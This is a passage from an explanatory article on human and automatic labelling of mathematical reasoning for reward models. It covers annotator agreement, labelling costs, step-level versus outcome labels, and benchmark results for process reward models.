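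The main change was to ask annotators to look for major errors and omissions. In a pilot, some had questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, which the picture didn't make clear. Under the new instructions, annotators were to ignore such questions but count a logical gap in a mathematical solution as a serious omission.

Unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two, because when three people split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. The improvement therefore corresponds to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to about 83%. These figures cover general image questions as well as mathematics, so the gain for mathematics alone could be different.

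Even when instructions make clear what counts as an error, annotators can disagree because one of them misses it. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 model-written proofs, mostly for school competition problems, as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. A second judge also marked about 10% of the proofs, and a coordinator reviewed the disagreements and improved the guidelines where they were unclear. Most disagreements, however, came from errors that one judge had overlooked.

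The two judges agreed on 90.4% of these proofs. About 43% of all proofs in the collection were correct. If the same was true of the proofs with two judges, chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was about .80. Raw agreement was three points higher than in Uesato's evaluation, but kappa was more than twice as high, because "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts were both common. The judges could also decline to grade proofs that they found too convoluted or outside their expertise, which probably raised agreement.

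A binary verdict hides disagreements about how serious an error is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on the usual 0–7 scale. The researchers had made these solutions by inserting errors into correct ones, choosing each error so that the solution would lose a certain number of points under the official-style marking scheme.

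The experts gave the same mark on 28 of the 48 solutions (58%). Their marks were within one point of each other on 85% of solutions and within two points on 94%, and they differed by three points or more on the other three solutions. In a second check, two experts marked solutions into which a model had inserted errors. They gave the same mark 51% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

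A one-point difference between two experts' scores can reverse a preference, though it may be harmless on an exam. If one expert gives two solutions 5 and 4 points and the other gives them 4 and 5, the experts are within one point on both solutions but disagree about which is better.

### A high score after filtering

The preference dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. The chip company Nvidia released the dataset, which contains more than 40,000 comparisons of model answers. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer was much better) to 3 (the second was much better) and could not choose zero. They needed a relevant degree to score answers to prompts about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

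The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between annotators}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

In Nvidia's data, agreement between annotators was .894 for STEM prompts and .896 for general prompts, compared with .76 between Ospanov's two experts. Taken at face value, the Nvidia figures mean that qualified people agree about technical answers as much as they do about general ones.

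But Wang and colleagues calculated kappa after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people scored each pair. The researchers discarded the pair if anyone thought neither answer was valid. Otherwise they kept only the three scores closest to each other, and discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points.

Suppose five annotators give a pair of answers the scores −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, meaning three prefer the first answer and two prefer the second. The researchers' procedure keeps only −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset shows a clear preference for the first answer and hardly any disagreement.

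The 2-point limit never removes anything when five people score a pair, because at least three of them must prefer the same answer, and scores on the same side of zero can't differ by more than 2. Any five scores will therefore include three that look fairly consistent.

This effect alone could produce the reported kappa. If five annotators scored every pair at random, the average squared gap between the three scores kept for a pair would be about 1.0. The gap expected by chance, measured between kept scores from unrelated pairs, would be about 9.3. Weighted kappa would then be 1 − 1.0/9.3, or about .89. With three random annotators per pair, the 2-point limit would remove most pairs, and kappa for the rest would be about .83.

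Reward models trained on the real annotators' choices scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test that includes mathematics and code. Random labels could not have produced that score, so the annotators were not guessing. But the kappa of .894 is very weak evidence of how often people agreed before the filtering. It also doesn't show that STEM answers are as easy to judge as general ones, since the same procedure would push the agreement figures for both towards the same high value. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the filtering, strict recruitment and quality control.

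Filtering may be a good way to make training data because it removes careless votes. In mathematics, though, it can also remove correct votes, such as when two of five annotators notice an invalid step and the other three miss it.

*ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions, also selects for agreement, though less drastically. It used up to five annotators per solution and required three of them to agree. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also means the dataset can't be used to measure how often annotators disagree.

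### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Even unfiltered agreement is not the same as accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated how often their judges were wrong by assuming that each judge errs independently with the same probability $p$. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

If the judges' errors are independent, this gives an error rate of about 5%. Even without that assumption, 9.6% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 4.8%, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on whether a proof is correct, one of them must be wrong. The error rate could be much higher, since two judges who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

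Suppose that two judges both miss a well-hidden error in 5% of the proofs, and that each errs independently on about 5% of the rest. They would agree on about 90% of the proofs, but each would be wrong on about 10%, twice the rate you would estimate from their agreement if you assumed that all their errors were independent.

Shared mistakes of this kind are plausible, since one former olympiad competitor is likely to miss the same errors as another. For most of the project, the judges also saw a model's summary of possible problems in each proof, which could have drawn two judges' attention to the same places and away from others. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the model's before and after introducing the summaries, and found no significant change in agreement. This makes it less likely that the judges were copying the model, but two judges could still have missed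 the same error.

Belief bias can lead annotators to agree on the wrong answer. In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, nearly all of the 24 students accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Two of them picked at random would have given the same verdict about 84% of the time, and that shared verdict would almost always have been wrong.

To measure annotators' accuracy, a developer needs some items whose correct labels come from another source. One way to get them is to insert errors into proofs deliberately, as Ospanov and colleagues did, because the researchers then know where each flaw is before anyone grades the proof.

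## What does it cost to label reasoning?

Carefully checking one olympiad-level solution takes about two and a half hours of skilled work, which costs roughly $230 at the rates advertised for mathematical work in late 2026. Quicker checks cost a few dollars, but even these are too slow to apply to every answer a model writes during training, so people can label only a sample.

### A cost formula

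The labour cost of one usable label is

$$C = \frac{n \times h \times w}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of people who judge each item, $h$ is the hours each of them spends on it, $w$ is the hourly wage and $k$ is the share of labels the developer keeps. The formula leaves out recruitment, software and the supplier's margin, so real bills are higher.

The share of labels kept can affect the cost of each usable label as much as the wage does. Uesato's team dropped 21% of its training labels, which makes each remaining label about 27% more expensive. Crowd work can have a much higher rejection rate. *Are LLMs Better than Reported* (2024) used workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for a task outside mathematics. The workers all had approval rates above 97% on earlier work, but the researchers still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, often because the worker gave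 no meaningful explanation for the label. Paying for the rejected work would almost double the cost of each usable label. Refusing to pay avoids only part of the cost, since somebody has to read every submission to decide which ones to reject.

### Two and a half hours or six minutes

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports unusually complete figures for expert labelling. To test how well models find mistakes in proofs, the researchers had three leading models of the time write solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, then judged every step of 200 solutions.

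Each solution went through an initial grading and three rounds of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review another 63, and the slowest solution took up to four hours. That comes to 510 hours, or about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. The annotators needed this long even though they had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

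*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Four undergraduates judged 864 proofs in about 90 hours. Two of them read each proof, and a third settled disagreements. This works out to about six minutes of labour per proof, or about three minutes per reading.

Most of this gap probably comes from what each task required. The undergraduates gave one verdict per proof, so they could stop at the first fatal error. Pandit's annotators had to continue past an error and work out which later steps depended on it. They also had to check that the conditions held for each theorem used, and that the first case's argument worked for any second case described as "similar". They had to document every error, however minor.

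The undergraduates also had the advantage of seeing 48 proofs of each problem, so they could reuse their understanding of a problem dozens of times. Pandit's annotators had only two or three solutions per problem.

Three minutes is still very little time to read a proof, and most of Weber's mathematicians needed far longer for their harder arguments. The undergraduates may therefore have given up some accuracy for speed, and the two sets of labels differ in more than price.

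### Higher pay for crowd workers

High pay doesn't guarantee accurate labels. For *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected judgements of short model-written answers to school mathematics problems and questions about everyday situations. They found it hard to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even when average pay was above $30 an hour.

After getting poor labels from crowd workers, Golovneva and colleagues turned to five expert annotators, who rated each answer as a whole and marked errors in its steps, such as faulty logic, bad arithmetic and needless repetition. The experts took about two and a half minutes per answer. Golovneva and colleagues describe the trouble with crowd workers as a general experience, not the result of a controlled comparison. The problems were easy, and one is about how many cans of soda are left after a party, so the crowd workers'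 lack of advanced mathematics can't be the main reason for the poor labels.

### What specialists earn

Developers often buy expert labels from data suppliers, which recruit the annotators and manage their work. One of the largest is Mercor, which pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That average covers many professions, so it can't be used to work out a mathematician's hourly pay.

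Job advertisements give a better idea of the cost. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised rates from suppliers' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, the median for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour, with medians at individual suppliers ranging from $37 at Invisible to $114 at AfterQuery. Supplier medians varied even more for medicine and nursing, from $37 to $180, and for law, from $20 to $141, though these figures include jobs outside the United States.

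Individual listings for mathematicians often offer less than $90 an hour. Mercor's *Mathematicians* offers $53 to $74 an hour for work that includes finding weaknesses in models' reasoning steps, and Outlier's *Math Expertise for AI Training* offers up to $50. Another Mercor listing, for people with doctorates, doctoral candidates and exceptional master's graduates, offers only $20 to $30. These are advertised rates, and actual earnings may differ.

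Some projects pay by the item and others by the hour. For *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, ByteDance and its partners paid doctoral students 2,500 yuan (about $350) for each question and worked answer they wrote, and 350 yuan (about $50) for each question they reviewed. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions. Each question took about two hours, so each answer cost about $200.

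### The price of one solution

Pandit's annotators spent 153 minutes per solution, which would cost $229.50 at $90 an hour. All 200 solutions would cost about $46,000, or $25 per step. The lowest and highest supplier medians for mathematics and science give a range of $94 to $291 per solution. These are estimates at late-2026 rates, not what Pandit and colleagues paid.

The table applies the same wage to four labelling tasks, including the comparison of video clips in Christiano's 2017 experiment.

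| Task | Labour per item | Cost at $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two short video clips | 3–5 seconds | About $0.10 |
| Mark errors in a short answer (Golovneva and colleagues) | About 2.5 minutes | About $4 |
| Judge a whole proof, with two readers (Yang and colleagues) | About 6 minutes | About $9 |
| Judge every step of a proof, with review (Pandit and colleagues) | 153 minutes | About $230 |

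If annotators checked both proofs in a comparison as thoroughly as Pandit's did, each comparison would cost about $460, several thousand times as much as comparing two clips. Discarding a fifth of the comparisons would raise the cost of each one kept to about $570.

### Why people can't grade every attempt

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to judge proofs, with over 18,000 examples and more than 300 training steps. For each example, the model produced a group of attempts, each of which needed a reward. If each group had eight attempts, a common choice, the run would have produced about 144,000 attempts.

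Those attempts were written assessments of proofs, and a program could reward them by comparing the final verdict with a stored label. If they had instead been olympiad-level proofs that people had to grade, at 153 minutes each, the grading would have taken about 367,000 hours and cost $33 million. At six minutes each, it would still have taken about 15,000 hours and cost $1.35 million.

A rich developer might be able to afford this. Even the larger sum is only about eight days of Mercor's payments to its contractors. The delay would be harder to accept. Each training step changes the model, and the next attempts should come from the changed version, so people would have to grade every step's proofs before training could continue. With about 60 examples per step and eight attempts at each, that is 480 proofs. Pandit's 52 annotators would need about three working days per step, and more than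 three years for all 300 steps.

This was also a small run by industry standards. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the researchers were at a university. Developers of the leading commercial models keep their training methods secret, but their runs are probably much larger. Pandit and colleagues conclude that experts cannot audit every attempt and that training on open-ended problems needs automatic evaluation.

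Active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to label, makes each human label more useful, but a reward model still has to extrapolate from the labeled examples.

### Few people are qualified

The formula assumes that a developer can always hire more labellers at the same wage. That is roughly true for school arithmetic, but not for research mathematics, where a proof in one field can be unreadable to an expert in another. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, doctoral students could write and review questions only in their own specialities. A developer who wants two independent opinions on a proof therefore needs two experts in its field, and there may not be many.

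The data supplier Mercor's *Mathematics Research Collaborator (Part-time)* offers $80 to $110 an hour to a "select cohort" of accomplished mathematicians in the United States, well above the pay in its more general listing. Mercor's *Mathematics Researchers (Part-time)* recruits for a standing list of mathematicians. The company keeps this list open even when it has no suitable project, because new projects start at short notice.

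Higher pay can draw specialists away from other work, but training new ones takes years. A shortage can also increase the hours each label takes, since a developer who can't find the right specialist may hire a mathematician from a neighbouring field, who has to learn the background first.

### Labels lose value as models improve

Labels on reasoning steps can become less useful over time, even though a correct label stays correct. A reward model has to evaluate the current language model's output, and newer models make different mistakes.

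Thousands of labels on algebra slips, such as expanding 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, may be little help with a proof that takes a limit without checking that the function is continuous. Yang and colleagues found that error in one model-written proof. Models of the same generation also tend to make different errors, which is one reason Yang and colleagues collected proofs from four of them.

Some indirect evidence of ageing comes from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions, which came from weaker models, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify solutions. The newer Hard2Verify problems were also harder and more often required a full proof, so the change in models can't account for the whole drop.

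Better models can also make each new label more expensive. A reader can reject a bad proof at its first fatal error but has to read a sound one to the end. As more of a model's proofs become sound and the remaining errors become harder to spot, checking a proof takes longer on average, and fewer people can do it reliably.

When a new model arrives, a developer can still use the problems and their official solutions, as long as the problems are hard enough to be informative. But the judgements of the old model's attempts lose value, and making those judgements took Pandit's annotators 510 hours.

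## Does labelling each step work better than ranking whole answers?

Reward models for mathematics are generally better when trained on step labels than on outcome labels. Step labels probably also work better than rankings, although the main experiments didn't test rankings directly. Human labels have worked better than automatic ones, which are often wrong. But a general-purpose model that reasons before judging can now find errors better than reward models trained on large sets of step labels.

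### What the location of an error adds

A choice between two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. A label that gives the first wrong step in a 15-step solution has 16 possible values, one for each step and one for "no error", so it carries up to four bits. The annotator also reads only one solution instead of two.

An outcome label also carries at most one bit, and much less on hard problems. If 95% of a model's solutions are wrong, the average label carries only about 0.29 bits, because a wrong solution is the expected result. Marking the first error still adds information, since its position varies from one wrong solution to the next.

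In the earlier fraction problem, the polished solution went wrong when it expanded 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7. If an annotator ranks it below the clumsy solution, the ranking doesn't show whether the fault was in the algebra, the full sentences or the boxed result. Step labels mark the expansion as wrong and the lines before it as correct. Working out which part of an answer is to blame is called credit assignment, and Lightman and colleagues believe that step labels did well in their experiments because they make it easier.

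### How OpenAI built PRM800K

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 model-written solutions to problems from MATH. They then dropped the labels used for quality control and those from tasks a labeller couldn't complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In the first phase, the model proposed several versions of each step and the labeller judged them all. The solution then continued from a good version picked at random. If every version was bad, the labeller could write a step. This was slow because many versions were nearly identical and solutions went through long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made no progress. The researchers abandoned the method after about 40,000 labels, 5% of the final dataset.

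In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. Before starting, each labeller had to judge 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed more test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. As before, labellers saw the correct final answers but no reference solutions.

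The second phase ran in ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the reward model between rounds. In each round, the reward model scored many solutions, and the researchers mostly showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. Such a solution must contain at least one mistake that the reward model penalised too little. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85% in the first phase. However, 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because wrong solutions often begin with correct steps.

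One record in the dataset concerns the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In its third step, the solution rewrites 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked the step as negative, rated four alternative versions of it, and stopped, leaving the other 13 steps unlabelled. The task took less than five minutes.

Stopping at the first error made step labels easier to compare with outcome labels. Both kinds show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Stopping there also means labellers don't have to judge later steps that depend on the error. In the polished solution, x = 7 follows correctly from 5x = 6x − 7, but it is false, so a labeller could justify marking it right or wrong. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of error-finding in science and logic, still labels only the first error for this reason.

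### From step scores to a better choice

A process reward model reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability $p_i$ that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

When the step scores are multiplied together, a ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores 0.82. If one step gets 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.08. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions, since 30 steps at 0.98 give only 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference in their tests.

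"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a reward model trained on labels for each step by having it choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training. The solution it chose had the correct final answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions to each, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

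The two reward models learned from different solutions, so this comparison was not controlled. The outcome-trained model learned from over ten times as many solutions, and the step-labelled solutions were mostly wrong ones selected for being convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size, whether the outcome labels came from the large model or from checking final answers.

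Using a model in place of human annotators makes this result a little less convincing. The model's mistakes may be more regular than the varied and partly random mistakes people make, and easier for a smaller model of the same kind to learn.

None of these experiments included rankings. But if one of two solutions is right and the other wrong, a ranking adds no information beyond their outcome labels. Rankings could add information when both solutions are wrong, if annotators can agree on which mistake is worse.

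The test also graded only final answers, so a chosen solution could still contain bad reasoning. The reward model missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same colours again. The solution counted one way for Bob to return each colour, but Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved, so the probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

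Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final-answer accuracy on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why their results differ, because in their experiments a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. GSM8K solutions are also short, so the faulty step is easier to find without step labels.

The large reward model also replaced human annotators in a test of active learning. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem, and the researchers built training sets from high-scoring ones. The highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers made up 80% of these sets. The researchers estimated that choosing solutions at random would require about 2.6 times as many labels for the same performance.

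The cost saving could be smaller with human annotators. A model labels a convincing wrong solution as quickly as an obvious one, but a person may need much longer and may miss the error altogether. The researchers also tried retraining the small model as data came in, much as they had between the rounds of PRM800K, but this was unstable and brought no improvement.

### Labelling steps without people

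Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with repeated attempts to finish the solution. Starting from the step in question, a language model writes several continuations, and a program compares their final answers with the reference answer. If $c$ of $N$ continuations are correct, the step gets one of two labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

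Suppose a model writes eight continuations from each of three steps, with these made-up results:

| Step | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label | True verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct | Correct |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct | Wrong |
| A sound first step in a very hard problem | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong | Correct |

In the second row, seven of the eight continuations end with x = 7. The eighth also gets 7, but then substitutes it into the fraction, gets 7/14 instead of 2/5, and corrects the expansion. It ends with the correct answer, 14, so the hard label marks the bad step as good. The bad step's soft label is low but still higher than that of the sound step in the third row, so no cut-off on the soft label can separate right steps from wrong ones here.

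Using more continuations makes a hard label more likely to accept a bad step and less likely to reject a sound one. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing a bad step, the chance that the step gets a good hard label is $1 - 0.9^N$, where $N$ is the number of continuations. This is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. If a problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations from a sound step succeed, the chance that the step gets a bad label falls from 66% with four continuations to 43% with eight.

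Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the hard labels they had produced by sampling continuations of each step. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step and became less accurate with more. Sampled step labels still trained a better reward model than outcome labels did. When choosing among 256 solutions that a Llama 2 model generated for each MATH problem, the reward model picked a correct one 44.5% of the time with step labels and 40.4% with outcome labels.

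Accuracy seems to be lower on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared sampled labels with PRM800K's human ones. The hard (binary) labels were 61% to 67% accurate, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% when they used a model judge to find continuations that had succeeded only by correcting the step, and counted these as failures.

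Sampled labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labelled 1,000 solutions with each of two models, and the hard labels matched on only 79% of the steps. Agreement was lower for longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Labelling about a million steps, with eight continuations each, took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 83 seconds per step.

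*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces both the errors and the computation needed. It divides the estimated success rate after a step by the estimated success rate from the question alone, and labels the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. If seven of eight attempts from the question alone succeed but only one of eight does after the bad expansion, the ratio is about 0.14, so the step is correctly labelled wrong. On a hard problem, a sound step that leaves a low success rate unchanged has a ratio of 1 and is labelled correct.

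Researchers saved time by testing a step near the middle of the solution, then searching only the half that should contain the first error. Together with other savings, this cut labelling work by 64% compared with testing the steps in order.

Stronger models may undo some of this improvement because they often recover from bad steps. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave reasoning models a wrong first step and let them continue as if they had written it. It reports that accuracy typically fell by only 3.7% to 11.4%, and one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was unaffected. For that model, the ratio would be about 1, so the wrong step would look sound.

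### Human, model-judged and sampled labels compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained four process reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using labels from different sources. For one set of labels, they used Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, to judge every step. They then tested the reward models in two ways.

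The first test was ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. If it finds the first error in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and accepts a share $b$ of the sound ones, its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model can't score well by accepting every solution. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data, for example, accepted 95% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so its F1 on those problems was 7.7%.

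In the second test, the reward models chose among eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked only the final answers.

| Source of step labels | Labelled examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampling, the researchers' data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
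| Sampling, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Training on human labels produced the best error-finder with the least data. The model judge and the researchers' sampling labelled the same solutions, so their scores of 46.5 and 40.1 are the fairest comparison in the table. The human labels were for solutions written by a different model, which could have helped or hurt. Sampling did best on GSM8K, but on olympiad problems its F1 was 19.4, against 39.4 for the model judge and 50.7 for human labels. This fits the explanation that sampling fails when the model writing the continuations can't reliably solve the problem.

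Three of the four sources are in the opposite order in the last column, but gaps of about a point are too small to read much into.

 All four reward models also did worse than simply picking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time.

Evaluating process reward models by final answers can penalise a good one. If a solution reaches the right answer through a bad step, a reward model that detects the step will lower that solution's score and may choose a different solution with a wrong answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore treats recognising right answers and finding wrong steps as separate abilities that need separate tests.

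Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also found that some process reward models had shifted towards judging the final answer. Four of the models they examined gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Because the lowest score largely determines the product of the step scores, these models behaved much like reward models trained on outcome labels.

Multiplying step scores works poorly for sampled labels. A sampled score estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly, so three steps with scores of 0.5 suggest a 50% chance of success. Multiplying them gives 12.5%, because it counts the same uncertainty three times. For reward models trained on sampled labels, the researchers got better results by using only the last step's score.

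Combining two imperfect sources of labels, sampling and a model judge, worked better than sampling alone. The researchers kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same point, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger filtered set of 1.5 million examples, their 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5 and their 72-billion-parameter model 78.3.

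### Judges that write out their reasoning

Most of these process reward models output only a score for each step. Newer ones write an analysis of the step before giving a verdict, as a prompted model judge does. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind to check whether each step is valid, agrees with earlier steps, helps answer the original question and remains valid given the steps that follow. The table combines their ProcessBench results with those from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

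| Model | How it judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General model, reasons first | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained to score steps | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Trained to write an analysis | 75.8 |
| GPRM-4B | Trained to write an analysis | 74.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | Trained to write an analysis | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained to score steps | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General model, reasons first | 71.5 |
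| GPT-4o | General model | 61.9 |

The best result comes from o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that the researchers prompted but didn't train further. OpenAI hasn't published the details of the model's training, so step labels may have contributed to its ability. But a developer who uses such a model as a judge doesn't need to collect step labels.

Among models trained specifically for the task, the advantage of writing an analysis is less clear. GPRM-4B, which writes one, beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by less than a point on ProcessBench, though it is smaller and used less training data. The gap is larger on PRMBench, another test of error-finding, at 73.9 to 65.5. Scoring models have a practical advantage, because they can score every step in one pass over the solution without generating text.

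The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reward models that write text handle unfamiliar data better. However, a model's written explanation isn't necessarily the reason for its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that on subjective questions, a judge's reasoning often justifies a biased decision after the fact.

The two approaches also tend to make different mistakes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 process reward models and 11 general models on 3,595 solutions in science and logic. The process reward models tended to miss errors, while the general models tended to report errors that weren't there. Both types performed worse than they did on mathematics, and most of the process reward models had been trained only on mathematical examples.

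Instructions can make a judge more likely to reject steps. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a model to score each step +1, 0 or −1, and to give −1 to anything ambiguous or impossible to verify. This rule may be sensible for a proof, but it would penalise a correct solution that skips routine algebra.

### When a solution corrects itself

Reasoning models often write long traces in which they try an idea, identify a mistake and start again. Labelling only up to the first error leaves everything after it unlabelled, including the correction. A reward model trained on these labels therefore has few examples of recovery to learn from. Multiplying the step scores also gives a trace with one bad step the same low score whether or not a later step repairs it.

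Yang, He and colleagues tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. Some had no errors, and others contained errors that the model solving the problem later corrected. The table shows how often each reward model recognised the solutions as correct.

| Reward model | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
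| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether these rejections are mistakes depends on what the developer wants to reward. An invalid step makes a proof bad, but a trace is closer to a mathematician's rough work, where a crossed-out line does no harm. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes the stricter view and labels everything written so far instead of the latest step, so a trace that contains an error counts as wrong however it continues.

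Yang, He and colleagues instead label every step. They mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if its own algebra is valid. A step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right, and so do later steps that depend only on it. In the fraction problem, they would mark x = 7 wrong, but the line that returns to 2(3x − 7) and expands it correctly would be right.

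Labelling past the first error produced more labels from each solution, but only a small improvement. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, a reward model trained on the full labels picked a correct one 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a model trained on the same solutions cut off at the first error. Adding enough cut-off solutions to equalise the number of labels raised the second model to 79.2% as well. On a harder competition, the full labels did better by only two problems out of 30.

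It can also be hard to tell an error from a useful detour without reading the later steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that a reward model without access to later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and misplaced it in 37.6%. Giving it the later steps reduced the rate of misplaced errors to 15.7%, largely because it stopped marking useful detours as errors. But a developer who wants to score a step while the solution is still being written must first generate the rest.

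Only some backtracking is useful. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces from one model on competition problems. Isolated early corrections were often compatible with correct reasoning, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. A label that records only the first error can't distinguish these patterns.

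Human annotators lose much of the time they would save by stopping at the first error, because they have to read such traces to the end and keep track of which steps depend on an abandoned idea. The competition traces in Yang, He and colleagues' data averaged about 26 steps and 13,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The researchers therefore gave the labelling to o1, a larger relative of o1-mini, and asked people with university degrees to check a sample. The checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 66.8% of GPT-4o's. But they saw the model's explanation alongside each label, and a persuasive explanation could have led them to accept some wrong labels.

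## Would unlimited, error-free rankings be enough?

Even with unlimited, error-free rankings, a developer may be unable to tell which version of a model is best, because a ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. This matters whenever a change to the model improves some answers and worsens others. Rankings can be enough when only correctness matters, but only if annotators can call two right answers a tie.

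Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) make the general argument in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They imagine an annotator who never errs and will compare as many answers as the developer likes. In some related results, the loss of information comes from disagreement between annotators, but this result applies even with only one annotator.

### Choosing among strategies

Zhao and colleagues treat a pre-trained model as a fixed set of strategies, such as working straight through a problem or stopping often to check. In their account, training only changes which strategy the model uses for each question. The model sorts questions into a limited number of internal categories and treats questions in a category alike, so it can't pick the ideal strategy for every question.

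Their simplest example has three questions, three strategies and a model that can't tell the questions apart. These values for the answers fit it:

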